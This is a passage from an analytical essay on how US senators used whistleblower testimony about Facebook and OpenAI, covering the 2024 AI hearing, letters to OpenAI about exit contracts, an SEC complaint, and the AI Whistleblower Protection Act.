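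Facebook attacked Haugen's inside experience. Blackburn read out a message from a company spokesman, who said that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and "has no direct knowledge of the topic". Haugen had already told several senators that she had not worked directly on the matter they were asking about. Blackburn responded by inviting Facebook to send someone to testify under oath. The documents weakened the company's objection, because senators could read the research whether or not Haugen had carried it out. The 2024 witnesses brought no comparable set of internal papers, so much more depended on what they had personally seen.

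In a single round of questions, Markey used Haugen's courage, her inside experience and her endorsement. He gave her the warmest praise, calling her a hero, then asked twice whether, based on her time at Facebook, she thought the company was telling the truth. He then described three of his own proposals, on addictive design, children's privacy and algorithms, and asked her about each. She said she supported all the measures in the children's privacy proposal, and answered the other two questions with broader calls for reform.

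Two senators treated the difficulty of speaking out as a general problem, so neither needed to establish how much Haugen herself had risked. John Thune said that a bill he had co-sponsored would explore a federal programme for technology employees who report wrongdoing. Luján said Facebook had long been able to count on its workers' silence, quoted content moderators who had described a "culture of fear and secrecy", and asked Haugen whether such a culture existed. She answered that the company encouraged insularity.

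### Sarah Wynn-Williams's hearing in April 2025

Hawley was just as willing to talk about a witness's losses when she had suffered some. On 9 April 2025 he chaired a hearing of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who had written a memoir, *Careless People*. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025) reported in *Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company’s Stunning Complicity with China* that he accused the company of going "scorched earth" to silence her, listing a lawsuit, a gag order and the removal of her book from the shelves.

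This list exaggerated what had happened to the book. In March, an arbitrator had ordered her to stop promoting it under a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving, but shops kept selling it. Still, the order was a legal restriction, and Hawley named specific consequences in a way he had not the previous September.

Hawley also said that Facebook had "stopped at absolutely nothing to prevent today's testimony", which he took as a sign that the testimony was worth hearing. The argument rests on the company's conduct, so it provides little evidence of the witness's sincerity. A company's efforts to suppress a claim show that it expects the claim to hurt, but companies also fight damaging claims that are false, and a non-disparagement agreement covers both true and false criticism. Hawley still had to establish the facts, and he went on to question her about Facebook's dealings with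 the Chinese government and its plans to store user data in China.

Senators choose their own best moments for press releases, so this one cannot show how often Hawley or his colleagues praised Wynn-Williams's courage. It does show that Hawley was willing to discuss a witness's sacrifices, though he did not do so in 2024. He could have made a similar argument then about OpenAI's exit contract, which also threatened people who criticised the company, but Saunders had not yet described it when Hawley asked his questions.

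### How much of the praise was routine

Some of what senators say to whistleblowers is plainly courtesy. At the Haugen hearing, Mike Lee said he was grateful that she was "willing to make [herself] available". Minutes later he said he had appreciated the "willingness to be here" of Antigone Davis, the Facebook executive who had testified the week before, and then complained that her answers had been unclear. If senators thank both critics and company representatives for appearing, we can learn almost nothing from those thanks about whom they believe. Two of the seven entries for courage or conscience in 2024, Hawley's "willing to speak up" and Blumenthal's closing thanks, are not much stronger than Lee's remarks.

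Praise for courage is less automatic. Klobuchar thanked Haugen for her bravery in 2021 and said nothing similar to the four witnesses in 2024. Blumenthal made six such remarks in 2021 and one in 2024. Both were long-serving senators with established habits of courtesy, so the difference must have come from something about the occasion.

But the raw totals exaggerate the difference, because the 2021 hearing was long and the 17 senators who attended were all talking to one witness. Four of the 17 spoke of courage or bravery, compared with one of the seven who spoke in 2024, a gap too small to mean much. The change in Blumenthal's language is better evidence, since he chaired both hearings and spoke at length in each.

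The most likely explanation is that senators follow the witness's lead. Haugen told them about her personal risk, and Blumenthal answered in nearly the same words. None of the 2024 witnesses opened by describing a sacrifice, and Mitchell left her dismissal out of the account of her career. The 2024 witnesses also differed from one another, so a chair's praise for the whole group had to be vaguer than a description of the danger facing one person.

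Blumenthal also praised Haugen to encourage other whistleblowers in the technology industry, who he told her he believed wanted to come forward. Friends had told him that some Facebook employees wished they had her courage. Such public praise is partly a promise of honour and protection to people deciding whether to take the risk of coming forward. It can serve that purpose even if the senators have already made up their minds about the evidence.

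## Which of the witnesses' claims the senators took up

The senators used the witnesses mainly to explain general problems and to support laws they already wanted. None asked Saunders about the OpenAI security weaknesses he had described, the claim that depended most on his having worked there. But Blumenthal did take up a problem that his framework with Hawley had left out, which was that whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who reports a company's dangerous but legal conduct.

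The senators raised 25 topics in Hendrix's transcript, counting follow-up questions on the same subject as one topic. Blumenthal raised 11 of them. In about half of the 25, the senator started from something a witness had said or written for the hearing, but never from a claim that only Saunders had made. Blumenthal was the only senator to put a question to Saunders by name. Blackburn began, "Mr. Saunders, to the point you were just making", but his point had been about catastrophic risks. She went on to online privacy and put her question to Toner.

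### The claims and what became of them

| Claim or recommendation | Witness | Did a senator follow it up? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses would have let hundreds of OpenAI staff steal GPT-4 | Saunders | No | Saunders raised security again in three later answers |
| OpenAI's o1 model can help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Saunders | No | Saunders returned to biological weapons when asked about Jan Leike |
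| AGI is plausible in as little as three years | Saunders; Toner reported similar estimates by insiders | Blumenthal, in his opening speech and last question | He concluded that the date was not important |
| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board | Toner | Blumenthal's question prompted it, but nobody asked about the incident itself | Toner mentioned it again to Hawley |
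| Companies set launch dates first and fit safety work in afterwards | Toner, Saunders | Blumenthal, indirectly, by asking about pay and promotion | He repeated that incentives favour speed |
| Outsiders should test models before and after release | Saunders; Toner and Mitchell also supported outside checks | Padilla, by asking about a government testing agreement | Advice on access, funding and staff |
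| Companies have cut their trust and safety teams | Harris | Blumenthal | He put a report on the cuts into the record |
| Competition with China is a poor reason to avoid regulation | Toner | Hawley, then Blumenthal | Toner expanded on her argument |
| Nobody has a mature science of how training data affects a model's output | Mitchell | Padilla | Mitchell explained the problem by comparing it to baking |
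| Companies should study foreseeable harms before release | Mitchell | Klobuchar | She used it to ask about journalism |
| Training data can contain images of child sexual abuse | Mitchell | Blumenthal | Mitchell asked for a lawful way to search for them |
| The law should require licensing, liability and labelling | Harris | Durbin and Kennedy | Durbin welcomed the endorsement; Kennedy asked what each would achieve |
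| Whistleblower protection should cover dangers that are legal | Saunders, Toner | Blumenthal | He restated the point and called it very important |

### What Saunders and Toner reported about OpenAI

Saunders's claim about theft left obvious questions open. He said the weaknesses had lasted for "long periods", but not when OpenAI discovered them or whether it had fixed them before he left. A senator could have asked, privately if the answers were sensitive. Five senators had already asked OpenAI in July how it prevented the theft of its models, according to CDO Magazine's *US Senators Seek Clarification from OpenAI on AI Safety and Employment Practices*. None of the five spoke at the September hearing.

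Saunders gave the subcommittee three more chances to ask about security. In his answer about Leike, he said companies would have to "nail security" before they found out what dangerous models could do. When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed its researchers down. Later he argued that if a foreign government stole an advanced system, America and its rival could end up in a standoff, each afraid the other would use it. This argument addressed the senators' worry about losing to China, but Blumenthal did not pursue it.

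Saunders's claim about biological weapons was easier to check because it did not depend on inside knowledge; he had resigned seven months before OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI said in its safety report on the model, published days before the hearing, that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company rated the risk as medium because such experts already knew a great deal and the model could not replace the laboratory skills that other people would need. Saunders reported the finding accurately but left out these limits.

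In his prepared testimony, Saunders also told the senators that o1 had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to "winning a gold medal". According to OpenAI's announcement, a version of o1 with extra training in programming finished around the middle of the field with the 50 attempts per problem that the competition's rules allowed. It reached a gold-medal score only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 attempts. Saunders offered the result as evidence of rapid progress towards AGI, so asking about the test conditions would have helped senators judge his forecast.

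In the transcript, no senator connected AI with biological weapons, although the audience member who wrote for Princeton CITP listed them among lawmakers' concerns. In his closing remarks, Blumenthal compared AI with research that makes viruses more lethal, to show that a technology can bring both benefits and dangers, but he did not mention what Saunders had said about o1.

Toner described two OpenAI incidents to Blumenthal. In the first, she said, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board, which was meant to coordinate safety between the two companies. When the *New York Times* reported the episode in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it and then acknowledged that it had tested an early version of the model in India.

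Her second example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched with a new voice assistant the day before a Google event. She said people inside the company had worried that OpenAI could not fully meet its safety commitments before the launch.

Congress had received warnings before it heard either example. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, had written to Altman the month before the hearing. They cited a 2022 test of an unreleased version of GPT-4 among several questionable episodes, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). No senator at the hearing asked the former director who was testifying what the board had learned about the India release or what it did next.

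Toner and Saunders both said that companies set a launch date and then decide how much safety work they can do. In her written statement, Toner asked senators to imagine planning rocket launches this way. Saunders said OpenAI would start telling customers when a product would ship, and the amount of safety work was then subject to "office politics". Blumenthal later said that companies' incentives pushed employees to "get to the market as soon as possible". This was close to the witnesses' claim, but he had already warned of a race to the bottom in his opening speech, so their answers may have given him little more than examples. However, he had seen their written statements before that speech and may have been drawing on them.

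Padilla took up outside testing by asking Toner and Mitchell about a recent agreement that gave the government's AI Safety Institute access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Toner expected much of the testing to happen behind closed doors, which she thought reasonable. She advised Congress to ask the institute whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed. Saunders had said that developers must share test results, but not with whom. Padilla did not ask him whether confidential testing would be enough, or put any other question to him.

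### OpenAI's response

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Saunders's testimony. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* contains no comment from the company. The Decoder's report on the hearing, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, quotes OpenAI as saying it took "no shortcuts in our safety process", but the company was responding to a *Washington Post* report that it had completed safety tests of GPT-4o in a week.

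OpenAI also announced that week that a Safety and Security Committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter would have broad powers to monitor the development and release of its models. Saunders had predicted such a response, telling the senators that OpenAI "will say that they are improving". The committee's creation does not show whether staff could once have stolen GPT-4, though the committee might well improve safety. The company's silence on that question is not an admission, since companies rarely gain by discussing old security flaws in public and no senator at the hearing had asked for a reply.

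### Hawley compares Altman's assurances with Toner's experience

Hawley questioned only Toner, and he made the most direct use of a witness's inside knowledge. He asked about the inaccurate safety information that she said Altman had given OpenAI's board, and she pointed to the deployment safety board and the India release. She did not say what Altman had told the directors about either, and Hawley did not ask her.

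Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 testimony that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for reviews and audits, improved the system's behaviour and put safety monitoring in place. He asked Toner whether this was accurate in her experience. She answered, "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way."

This exposed a weakness in Altman's assurance, even if it sounds evasive. He had described types of activity without setting a standard for them. A company that tests a model for a week and one that tests it for six months can both claim to test extensively. Toner said the question was how much testing was enough, and who decided under what incentives. Altman's words could be accurate whether a safety team helped plan a product from the beginning or received it a couple of weeks before launch and did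 what it could.

The India release would have tested Altman's statement more rigorously, but Hawley never compared the two, although Toner had mentioned the release twice. If Microsoft gave users the model before the safety board had approved it, Hawley could have asked whether OpenAI had by then completed the steps Altman described. The answer might have depended on whether a Microsoft trial counted as a release by OpenAI.

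Hawley's last question about OpenAI was whether it was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said this depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive forecasts were right, and was somewhat less concerned otherwise. Hawley was short of time and moved on to China.

Warren and Trahan had already contrasted Altman's public comments with insiders' reports, but Hawley could question a former director under oath. Her answer gave him a reason to ask companies for specific information, such as how long they test a model and who can delay a launch, instead of accepting general assurances. He did not say at the hearing that he would do so, and her answer gave him no false statement to pursue.

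### Dangerous practices that break no law

Once he had described the threat to equity in OpenAI's exit contract, Saunders asked for official contacts who understood AI and could act on a report, and for legal protections that would cover risks to society even when nobody suspected a crime or other violation. After Mitchell had described how little guidance employees receive, Toner explained why existing laws might not help them:

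1. Few rules govern how companies develop AI, so a worrying practice may be legal.
2. Existing whistleblower protections may not apply to an employee who reports a legal practice.
3. The employee has to guess beforehand whether some law will apply. For example, the concern might or might not be financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets.

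Suppose an engineer discovers that her company released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company had told investors it had done the check, she might be able to report it for misleading them. If it had promised nothing, she might have no violation to report, although the danger to the public would be the same.

Blumenthal told Toner that her point was "really important" and restated it, saying that a failure to develop safety features might be harmful and unethical but still fall outside a strict reading of whistleblower laws. He did not mention the exit contract or Saunders's equity.

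Although Blumenthal credited Toner, Saunders had asked for the same protection a few minutes earlier. The Right to Warn letter, which Saunders had attached to his written statement, also objected that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity". Toner, unlike Saunders, had no known equity at risk, so Blumenthal's response to her version suggests that he was more interested in the legal problem than in what either witness had risked. But she also spoke last and explained the problem more fully, which could account for his response just as well.

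The exit contract and the gap in whistleblower law need different remedies. Banning contracts like OpenAI's would let former employees criticise a company more freely, but the company could still dismiss a current employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law. If Congress instead protected people who warn government officials about dangers, a contract might still stop a former employee from talking to journalists.

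Blumenthal may have thought that OpenAI had already dealt with the contract. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* reported that company spokesperson Hannah Wong said in July that OpenAI had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. But her statement did not bind other companies, and OpenAI could change its policy again. After Saunders's account, a legislator could still have asked, for example, how common these contracts were and whether federal law should ban them.

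### Support for existing bills

In three of the 25 topics, a senator mentioned legislation he or she already wanted before asking the question. Klobuchar did this twice. She mentioned a bill on compensation for journalism that she was sponsoring with Kennedy, cited Mitchell's advice about foreseeable harms, and asked how AI might affect the news business. Mitchell replied that models trained on old articles cannot report new events, and that editors may trust machine-written text too readily. She agreed that journalists should at least be paid when developers use their work.

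Klobuchar then described two bills on election deepfakes and asked Harris whether he agreed that AI posed a serious risk to elections. Harris had worked on the subject for years and had helped write similar bills in California, so he was very unlikely to say no. Klobuchar spent much of the remaining time complaining that Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, was obstructing her bills. Blackburn likewise called for a federal privacy law before asking Toner about Meta's use of British users' posts to train AI. Toner said the case might show that Britain's existing privacy law had made Meta more careful.

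The count would be higher if it included bills that senators promoted outside their questions. In his opening speech alone, Blumenthal praised the framework, his children's online safety bill, Klobuchar's election bill, and Durbin and Chris Coons's bill on deepfakes. Blackburn ended her questions by promoting a bill against AI imitations of performers, but did not ask the witnesses about it.

Kennedy had co-sponsored a bill on labelling AI-generated content in 2023, but he did not mention it when he asked Harris about labelling. He asked what good each proposal would do, including what a licence would achieve and why existing law on negligence and contracts was not enough. Toner told him it was unclear how to divide responsibility between the companies that build an AI system and those that put it to use, and that the law had not dealt very successfully with similar problems in cybersecurity.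 Kennedy's sceptical questions drew out more of the reasoning behind the proposals than Klobuchar's friendly question about elections did.

### Blumenthal on the date of AGI

Blumenthal used insiders' forecasts to create urgency at the start of the hearing but dismissed their importance at the end. In his opening speech, he said that human-level AI was "very far from science fiction" and that the latest prediction put it one to three years away. Before closing, he said he would not ask when human-level AI would arrive, then invited anyone who wished to answer. Only Saunders gave a number, his estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic danger within about three years.

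Harris told Blumenthal that the answer might not matter much. Harris worked on bias and disinformation, but at conferences he had met researchers who feared that AI would wipe out humanity. They wanted nearly the same policies as he did, including licensing, liability and ways to identify AI-made content. Blumenthal agreed that the date "isn't that important", because AI was already causing harm. He said he would not believe anyone who told him the danger was five or ten years away, since the consequences of being wrong would be disastrous.

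This is a good argument for policies that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as whistleblower protection, but it is less helpful for deciding how strict other rules should be or how much public money to spend. Toner had told Hawley that whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate depended on the speed of progress. If she was right, a senator who sets the forecasts aside cannot fully answer Hawley's question.

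Saunders and Toner had both pointed to a way to rely less on forecasts. Under what Toner's written statement called "if-then commitments", developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and take extra precautions once a model reached a set level. Lawmakers could then write rules without knowing when models would reach that level. But the rules would depend on reliable tests, and Toner had warned that the science of measuring AI's progress and risks was "extremely immature". No senator asked how such rules would work.

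### Research on how Congress uses hearings

In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You studied whom Congress asks for information. They assembled data on 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and compared how much analytical information different types of witness provided. They found that partisan considerations can affect whom committees invite and how much they rely on outsiders.

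The subcommittee's Democratic chair and senior Republican were working together in September 2024, so simple partisanship does not explain the choice of witnesses. But the two senators agreed about regulation, and so did the witnesses they heard. The study is less useful for explaining what happened to the witnesses' claims, since a committee can invite well-informed people and then ignore much of what they know.

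In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Park studied legislators' grandstanding, which she defined as using a hearing to send a political message instead of gathering information. She had people judge a sample of statements from 12,820 transcripts of House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016, then trained a computer model on their judgements to score the rest. Grandstanding was more common among members with less power to legislate, such as those in the minority party when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

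Klobuchar's complaint about McConnell resembles this pattern. Her bills had passed the Rules Committee but had stalled before a full Senate vote, so a public appeal was one of the few things she could still do for them. Blumenthal, who as chair had more control over the subcommittee's work, asked many open questions. But he also had more time than anyone else, and Park studied the House, where the rules and incentives differ. Park's findings could explain these exchanges, but they cannot establish why either senator spoke as they did.

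### Contact outside the hearing

The senators probably used more of the testimony than the transcript shows. Each had five minutes in the first round, and only Blumenthal asked a second set of questions. He placed all the written testimony in the hearing record, so staff could use a claim even if no senator had asked about it. Mitchell, who had already met congressional staff, offered during the hearing to talk privately about how to search training data for illegal images. The senators' staff may also have asked Saunders about OpenAI's security, with no public record of it.

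Written questions after a hearing are easier to track, because the Judiciary Committee publishes some of the replies. After his 2023 appearance, Altman (2023) sent senators written answers about testing for dangerous capabilities, along with OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. After a hearing on chatbots in September 2025, Senator Coons asked Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, whether technology companies obstructed independent research. Within a month, Torney (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record* that companies' terms of service created legal uncertainty for researchers.

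The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the September 2024 hearing lists the four witnesses' statements but no written questions or answers. The senators may not have sent any, or the committee may not have published them.

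## What senators wrote in letters and in the federal whistleblower bill

Between 22 July and 8 August 2024, seven senators and one member of the House sent Altman three letters questioning OpenAI. None of the seven senators spoke at the subcommittee's hearing that September. In all three letters, the lawmakers treated the pressure on employees as a problem with the company's contracts and policies. They never cited a critic's sacrifices as a reason to believe the critic. Grassley's 2025 whistleblower bill takes the same approach, and its sponsors' announcements do not mention the hearing.

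### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Grassley's letter grew out of a complaint that one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed with the SEC. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, their lawyer, Kohn (2024), called the company's agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis. He wanted the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct that employees might have been afraid to report because of them. He urged this in a letter to Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, on 1 July 2024. Grassley's office gave reporters a copy, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

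An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the rule in four ways:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
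- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees gave up any right to the rewards that the SEC pays for information leading to successful cases.

An employee who saw OpenAI mislead an investor would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to report it. Altman's assurance that the company had never taken anyone's vested equity does not resolve this complaint, because a contract's wording alone can break the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering contractor, over a confidentiality statement, although the agency knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting.

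The whistleblowers were anonymous, so senators could not have cited their sacrifices. The whistleblowers' lawyers praised their clients' courage in the letter to Gensler, but they had also given the SEC copies of the agreements, which officials could read without relying on anyone's word. The complaint's claims were still allegations when the senators took it up.

### Schatz's letter and OpenAI's reply

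Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Altman on 22 July with three other Democrats and Angus King, an independent. The five senators cited press reports on resignations at OpenAI, hurried safety tests, the SEC complaint and a hacker's break-in, but did not name any former employees (Senator Brian Schatz's office, 2024).

Most of their 12 questions were about safety and security, including how OpenAI prevented the theft of its models and whether it let independent experts test them before release. In two others, the senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other term that could penalise critics, such as a power to keep them out of "tender offers" for their shares.

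A tender offer is an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from a private company's employees. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so these sales were the main way for staff to turn equity into cash. OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity did not by itself protect critics, because if the company could exclude them from tender offers, it could still leave them unable to sell. The question shows that the senators or their staff had looked closely at how a company could make criticism expensive, and that they wanted the terms changed. They also pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report concerns, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

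Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July and promised that the company would keep its pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The senators had cited a *Fortune* article reporting that OpenAI had never fulfilled that pledge. Kwon also said OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees, except where the agreements bound both sides, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. The company had made the same exception in May.

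OpenAI also told the senators that in March 2024 it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for concerns, and that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. These commitments were useful, but they mostly described policies and did not show whether employees used the line or what happened to those who did.

### Grassley's letter on non-disclosure agreements

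Chuck Grassley of Iowa, then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) cited the SEC complaint, the Right to Warn letter and two *Washington Post* articles, one of which reported that OpenAI had hurried its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. He used that article to show what employees might need to report, and the complaint to show what might stop them. He did not mention vested equity or anything that a particular person had lost.

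His interest in such contracts long predated the controversy at OpenAI. He wrote that he had "sounded the alarm" about restrictive agreements for over a decade, and cited his work from 2014 and 2017 on agreements in government. The OpenAI whistleblowers gave him a new example to support a position he already held. In the terms Carol Weiss used for research, this is closer to political use than to a change of mind, though he still needed the facts in the complaint.

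Grassley wanted answers to three questions by 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms, and could he see the new agreements?
2. How many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had the company allowed it?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The request for a count of employees follows from the allegation that staff needed the company's permission. But the number would have been hard to interpret, because a count of zero might mean that nobody had anything to report, nobody dared to ask, or OpenAI did not require permission in practice.

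OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the press the same day that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Altman wrote on X that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity. Grassley's staff had asked for the agreements twice in July, and his spokesperson said that OpenAI had not yet supplied them. In a press release about his bill the following year, Grassley's committee mentioned the letter but not a reply.

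### Warren and Trahan on lost equity

Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan put the most emphasis on the threat to employees' money, and theirs is the clearest example of lawmakers treating that threat as evidence of a problem. In their letter of 8 August, published by Warren's office (2024), they wrote that OpenAI's contracts had made employees "choose between their financial future and their ability to speak out on safety concerns". They also doubted whether AI workers had enough legal protection, and said they wanted to know whether the federal government should intervene.

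Warren and Trahan quoted several insiders without naming them in the main text. One was Jan Leike, named only in a footnote, who had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They also quoted a statement that its author had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and attributed it to the open letter from current and former employees. The words came from Daniel Kokotajlo's farewell message to colleagues, which the *New York Times* had quoted. Warren and Trahan used his judgement of the company but left out his name and the roughly $1.7 million he had risked, which a politician looking for a hero would have mentioned.

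Their questions built on Kwon's answers to Schatz's group. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached OpenAI's board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. They asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed a disclosure and a signed contract forbade it. This was the weak point in OpenAI's assurances, since a company can rewrite a handbook while its old contracts remain in force. They also asked whether the government's AI Safety Institute could delay a release, and how OpenAI handled Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with it.

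Warren and Trahan set a deadline of 22 August. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Grassley, then chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced his bill on 15 May 2025. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists the original co-sponsors as the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn had questioned the witnesses in September 2024. Blumenthal, who had told Toner that her point about legal but dangerous conduct was "really important", was not an original co-sponsor.

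The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and contractors. It would forbid an employer to dismiss, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish them for reporting any of these:

- **A violation of federal law** connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
- **A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger"** that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The company need not have broken any law.
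- **A security lapse** that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire the most advanced AI technology.

The bill protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. It covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, but not reports to journalists or the public.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If there were no final decision after 180 days, that person could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. A whistleblower who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. For example, an engineer who lost ten months of pay at $20,000 a month would receive $400,000 plus interest.

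The bill also borrows its rules of proof from a law that protects airline workers. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This would help when a company punishes a whistleblower and claims another reason, the problem Mitchell had described. A whistleblower could still lose if the employer did have another reason.

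### Exit contracts under the bill

The bill would bar contracts from waiving the rights it creates, and bar companies from forcing an employee into private arbitration before she used them. A clause requiring OpenAI's permission to speak to Congress about a dangerous model would therefore be very hard to enforce. But the bill would not affect much of a contract like OpenAI's. A promise not to criticise the company in a newspaper would still apply, because the bill creates no right to speak to newspapers.

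The bill also probably would not have protected Kokotajlo's equity. He put it at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement, and the bill does not protect that refusal. He would have had a much stronger case if OpenAI had cancelled his equity because he had warned a senator about a danger, since the bill covers retaliation after employment ends. So the sponsors addressed retaliation for reporting to the government, while the contract that made the issue famous was mainly a threat to people who might criticise OpenAI in public.

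Senator Chuck Grassley accepted this limit. He said the bill was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality" in an interview his office published as *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*. A narrow bill is easier for business to accept, and companies have legitimate secrets.

### The reasons the sponsors gave

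Senator Chris Coons said he had long worried that technology companies knew much more than regulators about the risks of their products, according to his office's announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Grassley said that too many people working in AI felt unable to speak up, and the announcement attributed this to restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. Neither sponsor mentioned the hearing, its witnesses, or anything a named person had lost.

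In the interview, Grassley gave a more personal reason, saying that AI whistleblowers had come to him and told him "things aren't right". He also praised the motives of whistleblowers in general, calling them "patriotic Americans", but did not use this praise to argue that their claims were true.

Coons's office listed six endorsers, all organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, whose chairman is Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the SEC complaint. In a separate letter, 22 groups backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Neither list names a former AI company employee, so the sponsors did not use anyone's sacrifice to promote the bill. The groups argued instead that insiders are often the first to see danger, and that many of their warnings concern conduct that is "dangerous but not yet illegal".

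### Possible traces of the hearing

Parts of the bill do resemble what the witnesses had told the subcommittee. Most of those ideas were in circulation before September 2024.

| In the bill | Before the hearing | At the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for reports of dangers that break no law | The Right to Warn letter objected that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity | Saunders and Toner asked for this protection |
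| Protection for reports of security lapses | Schatz's group asked how OpenAI prevented theft of its models | Saunders said staff could have stolen GPT-4 |
| No waiver of rights by contract | The SEC complaint attacked terms that restricted reports to government | Saunders described OpenAI's exit agreement |
| Nothing on specialist advice for whistleblowers | The Right to Warn letter asked for an independent body with relevant expertise | Saunders wanted expert contacts in government, and Mitchell wanted an agency to call for advice |

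The protection for reports of legal but dangerous conduct is the part of the bill that the hearing is most likely to have influenced. None of the three letters had proposed it, and three of the bill's sponsors had attended the hearing, where witnesses asked for it. The Whistleblowers Blog reported that Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all called for whistleblower protection in their opening statements, so senators could have heard the idea without staying for Blumenthal's second round of questions. A fellow at Kohn's law firm wrote that article, so people close to the bill's supporters also knew what the witnesses had said.

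But the bill's drafters could have written this clause without the hearing. Grassley had cited the Right to Warn letter in August 2024, and since 1978 federal law has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." The drafters could have taken that phrase, added national security, and applied it to AI companies.

The link to the SEC complaint is much easier to document. Grassley obtained the whistleblowers' letter and wrote to OpenAI about it, and their lawyer then endorsed his bill. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites the complaint as background to the bill. Grassley's committee cited the open letter of June 2024 and his letter to OpenAI, but not the hearing that one of its subcommittees had held. The committee may have left out the hearing because a Democrat had led it and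 Grassley, the new chairman, wanted to promote his own work.

Hawley may have been thinking of a more recent witness, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who testified before his subcommittee five weeks before Grassley introduced the bill. She was then under an order enforcing her non-disparagement agreement with Facebook.

### Objections and progress in Congress

Advocates for whistleblowers have criticised the federal proposals for doing too little. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urged Congress to widen them in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They opened with Kokotajlo, who they said had to choose between nearly $2 million and his right to warn the public. Their account comes closer to honouring a sacrifice than anything the senators wrote, but it serves mainly to show that the law had offered him little protection.

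They also described an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Neither her case nor Mitchell's dismissal from Google is enough by itself to show that a company punished a critic, which is why the rules of proof are important.

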